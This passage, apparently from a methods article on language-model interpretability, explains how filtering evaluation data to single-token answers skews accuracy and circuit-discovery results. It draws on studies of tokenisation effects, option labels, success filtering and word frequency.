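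Guessing adds to the problem, because a model that doesn't know the answer will tend to guess a common one, and the filter keeps the common answers. On the largest part of LAMA, always giving the most frequent answer for each relation would score 22.0%, compared with 32.3% for the largest BERT. Researchers who filter the answers should recompute this guessing score on the remaining items, because the filter can raise or lower it.

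The filter also favours some languages over others. Lesci and colleagues note that multilingual tokenisers usually need more tokens for languages with less training text. If a researcher applies the same rule to questions in English and in a less common language, the second set may be much smaller and contain a higher proportion of international names.

### The effect of having one token

Familiarity isn't the only advantage of single-token answers. As Lesci and colleagues' comparison at the vocabulary cutoff showed, a string also gets more probability simply for having its own token. Their method, known as regression discontinuity, has four steps:

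1. The researchers ran byte-pair encoding well past the normal stopping point of 32,000 tokens. This gave every string a place in a queue and showed which ones would have come next.
2. They trained a model with the normal vocabulary. In its training text, strings before the cutoff were single tokens, and strings after the cutoff were split in two.
3. For each string, they averaged the log-probability that the model gave it in text held back from training.
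4. They fitted a line to these averages for about 5,000 strings around the cutoff, allowing for a sudden jump at the cutoff itself.

In symbols, the fitted model is

$Y = f(k) + \psi W$

where $Y$ is a string's average log-probability, $k$ is its place in the queue, and $W$ is 1 if the string is in the vocabulary and 0 if it isn't. The smooth function $f$ absorbs gradual differences such as frequency, and $\psi$ is the jump.

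For the model with 57 million parameters, the average was −7.72 just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 just outside. This difference of 2.88 nats (natural-log units) corresponds to the factor of about 17 given earlier. At 850 million parameters, the factor of 2.7 corresponds to a difference of about 1 nat.

Lesci and colleagues prove that the jump would be zero for a perfect model and at least about $\ln |V|$ for an untrained model that gives each of the $|V|$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. The untrained model gives a one-token string probability $1/|V|$ and a two-token string $1/|V|^2$. With 32,000 tokens, their log-probabilities differ by about 10.4 nats.

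The jump fell sharply from 10.4 in the first 2,000 training steps, then grew slowly for the rest of the 50,000, even though the model was improving. Training longer therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the jump.

The choice of tokeniser made little difference. WordPiece, the method BERT uses, gave a jump of 2.51 nats. A vocabulary of 8,000 tokens gave a smaller jump than one of 32,000, possibly because the model sees the strings around its cutoff more often.

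Split strings had lower probabilities on average, and their probabilities also varied more from one context to another. Such answers could therefore fail more erratically in a check with a fixed threshold.

The method measures the effect only near the cutoff, where strings are fairly rare. The fitted lines were nearly flat, though, so there is no sign that the effect changes quickly further away. Developers seldom publish which strings would have entered the vocabulary next, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models, and nobody can simply look up the size of the jump for a well-known model.

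### When only one of two answers is a single token

This effect can distort a comparison between a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 0.4 nats when both have the same number of tokens, and having its own token adds 1 nat to an answer's log-probability. If only the wrong answer has its own token, the model will appear to prefer it by 0.6 nats.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Measured preference for the right answer |
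|---|---|---|
| one token | one token | +0.4 |
| one token | two tokens | +1.4 |
| two tokens | one token | −0.6 |

The model has the same preference in every row, but it passes easily in the second and fails in the third. These figures compare the probabilities of whole answers. Scoring the split answer by its first token alone would raise that answer's score, which could cancel or outweigh the 1 nat.

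Using single-token answers on both sides removes the imbalance because both answers have the same number of tokens. Two answers of two tokens each would also remove it, so this is a good argument for matching token counts rather than for requiring single tokens.

When the answers can't be matched, a researcher can make each one the correct answer equally often. The average of +1.4 and −0.6 is +0.4, which is the preference without the tokenisation effect. This is exact only if the extra nat is the same in both directions. Lesci and colleagues measured an average over many strings, so individual pairs will deviate from it.

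### Rewording the prompt

A researcher can reword a prompt so that a single token completes it, instead of discarding the item. The greater-than study did this by putting the century in the prompt. For LAMA, questions such as "Who developed the theory of relativity?" were rewritten as statements such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

Rewording prompts keeps more items but can give away part of the answer. "Broadway is in the city of New" has a one-token answer, " York", but the model no longer has to choose between New York and Chicago. That is fine for studying how the model tells New York from New Orleans, but not for studying how it recalls where Broadway is, because the prompt already gives away much of the location.

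Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that the wording affects the score and that some relations had both better and worse wordings than the ones they chose. They therefore argue that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows. A better wording could indeed reveal more, but some correct answers come from guessing, so the score could also be above the share of facts the model knows.

### Replacing answers with letters

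Another way to get a one-token answer is to list several options and ask for the letter of the right one. This makes the output uniform, but the model now has to recognise the answer instead of producing it, and then match it to its letter.

Mueller and colleagues measured how much the labels can affect accuracy. They tested models on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, and changed only the option labels. One version numbered the options from 1 to 4, and another used random letters such as D, H, M and E.

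| Model | A to D | 1 to 4 | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

Qwen answers 73% of the questions correctly when the options are labelled with ordinary letters, but does no better than guessing when the letters are random. Changing the letters doesn't change how much science the model has learned. Its accuracy also fell from 1.00 to 0.52 with random letters on simple questions that state the answer in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the difficulty lies in using the labels.

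If a model scores well above chance when answering with the letters A to D, that is still good evidence that it can identify the right answer. A low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't know the answer. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did better when researchers scored the text of the options instead of the letters.

Letters can also change what a circuit search finds. Such a search compares the model's activity on the original prompt and on an altered one, so the circuit it finds reflects whatever differs between the two. Wu and Barez criticise MIB for altering prompts by relabelling the options, for example from letters to numbers. They argue that the circuits found this way mostly match labels and contain little of the reasoning that connects the question to the right option.

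Their own altered prompts keep the options and labels but replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so the circuit should include the components that use the question. But this circuit chooses among listed options, and a model may use other components when it writes an answer without them.

### Keeping only the items the model passes

Many researchers apply a second filter and keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. This can protect the faithfulness scores, which become unreliable when the model does badly.

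Wu and Barez scored Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a set of marketing questions by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one question, the model scored −0.04 with the original prompt and −0.16 with the altered one. A circuit that scored 0.10 then had a faithfulness of 2.15, as if it recovered 215% of the model's performance, because faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the difference between the model's two scores, which was small.

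Filtering would remove this question, but Wu and Barez change the measure instead:

$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\dfrac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\, 1\right)$

Here $L$ is the score, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit, $q$ the original prompt and $q'$ the altered one. The result is 0 for the marketing question. It always lies between 0 and 1, so no single prompt can dominate the average, and weak items can stay in the dataset.

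In the part of MIB that looks for particular variables inside a model, Mueller and colleagues keep an example only if the model answers the original prompt and every altered version correctly. For the easier ARC questions, the altered versions include random letters, changed positions of the right answer, and both changes together. Gemma-2 2B scored 0.55 with both changes, so at most 55% of the questions can pass the filter. It scored 0.79 on the original prompts, so the filter removes at least 24% of all questions even though Gemma answers them correctly in their original form.

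This filter suits MIB's purpose because an intervention is hard to interpret if the model fails on one of the prompts involved. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension. Results from the questions that pass the filter show how the model works when it can handle unusual labels, which may not be typical of how it answers science questions.

Filtering on success is a serious mistake if the researcher then uses the filtered items as evidence of the capability. For example, a model that ignores the sentence when choosing between two names might have a logit difference of +1 on half of 200 prompts and −1 on the other half. Its average logit difference is zero and its accuracy is 50%, as expected from a model that can't do the task. If the researcher keeps only the 100 prompts it passed, the accuracy rises to 100% and the average logit difference to +1.

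The capability check therefore has to include the accuracy measured before this filter. Retesting the surviving prompts with a different wording would also expose the problem, as long as the new wording changes which name the model tends to pick. A model that is only guessing should then fail about half of those prompts.

### Does the frequency of a token change the circuit?

Single-token answers favour frequent words, so a circuit found on them might not apply to rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether frequency changes the circuit when the task stays the same. They used five Pythia models, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in it.

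The task is to copy a word. The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must predict the target. The words in a sequence are unrelated and come from the same frequency band. The researchers matched the bands for word length and used only lower-case words, to keep length and capitalisation from influencing the result.

Word frequency affected the capability itself only in the smallest model, Pythia-70m. It was right 30.1% of the time in the lowest of the four main frequency bands and 67.0% in the highest, so a check on common words alone would have made it look much more capable. The larger models scored at least 92.9% in every band.

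The researchers then extracted 75 circuits and tested the ones from rarer words on common words, and the reverse.

| Model | Circuit from rarer words, tested on common words | Circuit from common words, tested on rarer words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1b | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that Pythia-1.4b probably doesn't use different mechanisms to copy rare and common words, although the bottom row looks like evidence that it does. Their search kept 3.2% of the model's connections for the lowest band and 2.5% for the highest, and the larger circuits contained most of the connections in the smaller ones.

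A further test started with the connections that appeared in every band's circuit and added those that appeared in only one. The added connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band they came from, depending on the model. Connections that did something specific to rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In all models except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

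Even when two searches covered the same band, the circuits they found in Pythia-1.4b shared only 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Much of the apparent difference between rare and common words is therefore noise in the search.

A researcher who keeps only common answers may well find the same mechanism that handles rarer ones, but the circuit they publish can lack connections that rarer answers need. The effect doesn't always run in this direction. In a second task, which tested whether verbs agree with their subjects, four of the five models showed circuits from common words doing better on rarer words than circuits from rarer words did on common ones.

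The study used only single-token words, so it doesn't show whether models handle split answers the same way. Copying a word also requires no stored knowledge, and frequency could matter more when a model has to recall a fact.

A researcher who adds longer answers to a dataset should analyse them separately at first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual methods average each connection's importance over all items, which assumes that the model uses the same mechanism for every item. If the model uses different mechanisms for short and long answers, the average may describe neither.

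### How 90% can hide 60%

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 questions (the numbers are invented), and 400 of them have single-token answers.

| Items | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (one token) | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Dropped (several tokens) | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

A researcher who tests only the kept items will report an accuracy of 90%. The overall accuracy is a weighted average,

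$A = k\,a_{\text{kept}} + (1 - k)\,a_{\text{dropped}}$

where $k$ is the share of items kept. With $k = 0.4$, it is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%. If the researcher then keeps only the questions that the model passed, 360 remain, which is 36% of the original dataset.

The easiest safeguard is to report how many items each filter removed. If 400 of 1,000 items survive and the model gets 90% of those right, its accuracy on the full set is between 36% and 96%, depending on how many of the dropped items it would get right. That range is wide, but the item count shows readers that the 90% applies to a minority of the questions.

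Testing a random sample of the dropped items narrows the range considerably. If the model gets 40 out of 100 right, the estimate for the dropped items is 40%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The estimate for the whole dataset is then 60%, with a standard error of about 3 points. This test needs one of the methods for scoring whole answers. The researcher should use the same method on some of the kept items, because otherwise part of the gap between kept and dropped items could come from the change of method.

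Wu and Barez show how to report discarded prompts and learn from them. In one experiment, they looked for prompts, such as "The doctor said that", on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred the stereotypical gender. Only 50 of 986 prompts qualified, and of those they kept the 32 for which they could find a highly faithful circuit. Switching off gender-related features in these circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average.

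They then repeated the experiment with all 50 prompts, using one circuit for each. The bias fell by 0.91 logits for the 27 prompts with highly faithful circuits and by 0.32 for the other 23. The first result alone would have overstated how well the method works on strongly biased prompts in general.

Researchers can also compare the kept and dropped answers, for example by their frequency in a large text collection, by language, or by how well known the people and places are. If the two groups differ greatly, researchers can compare the rarest single-token answers with the most common split ones. This is a rough version of Lesci and colleagues' method that doesn't require knowing the order in which tokens entered the vocabulary. If accuracy is similar in these two subsets but much lower among the rarest split answers, the gap in the full dataset probably has more to do with familiarity than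 with token count.
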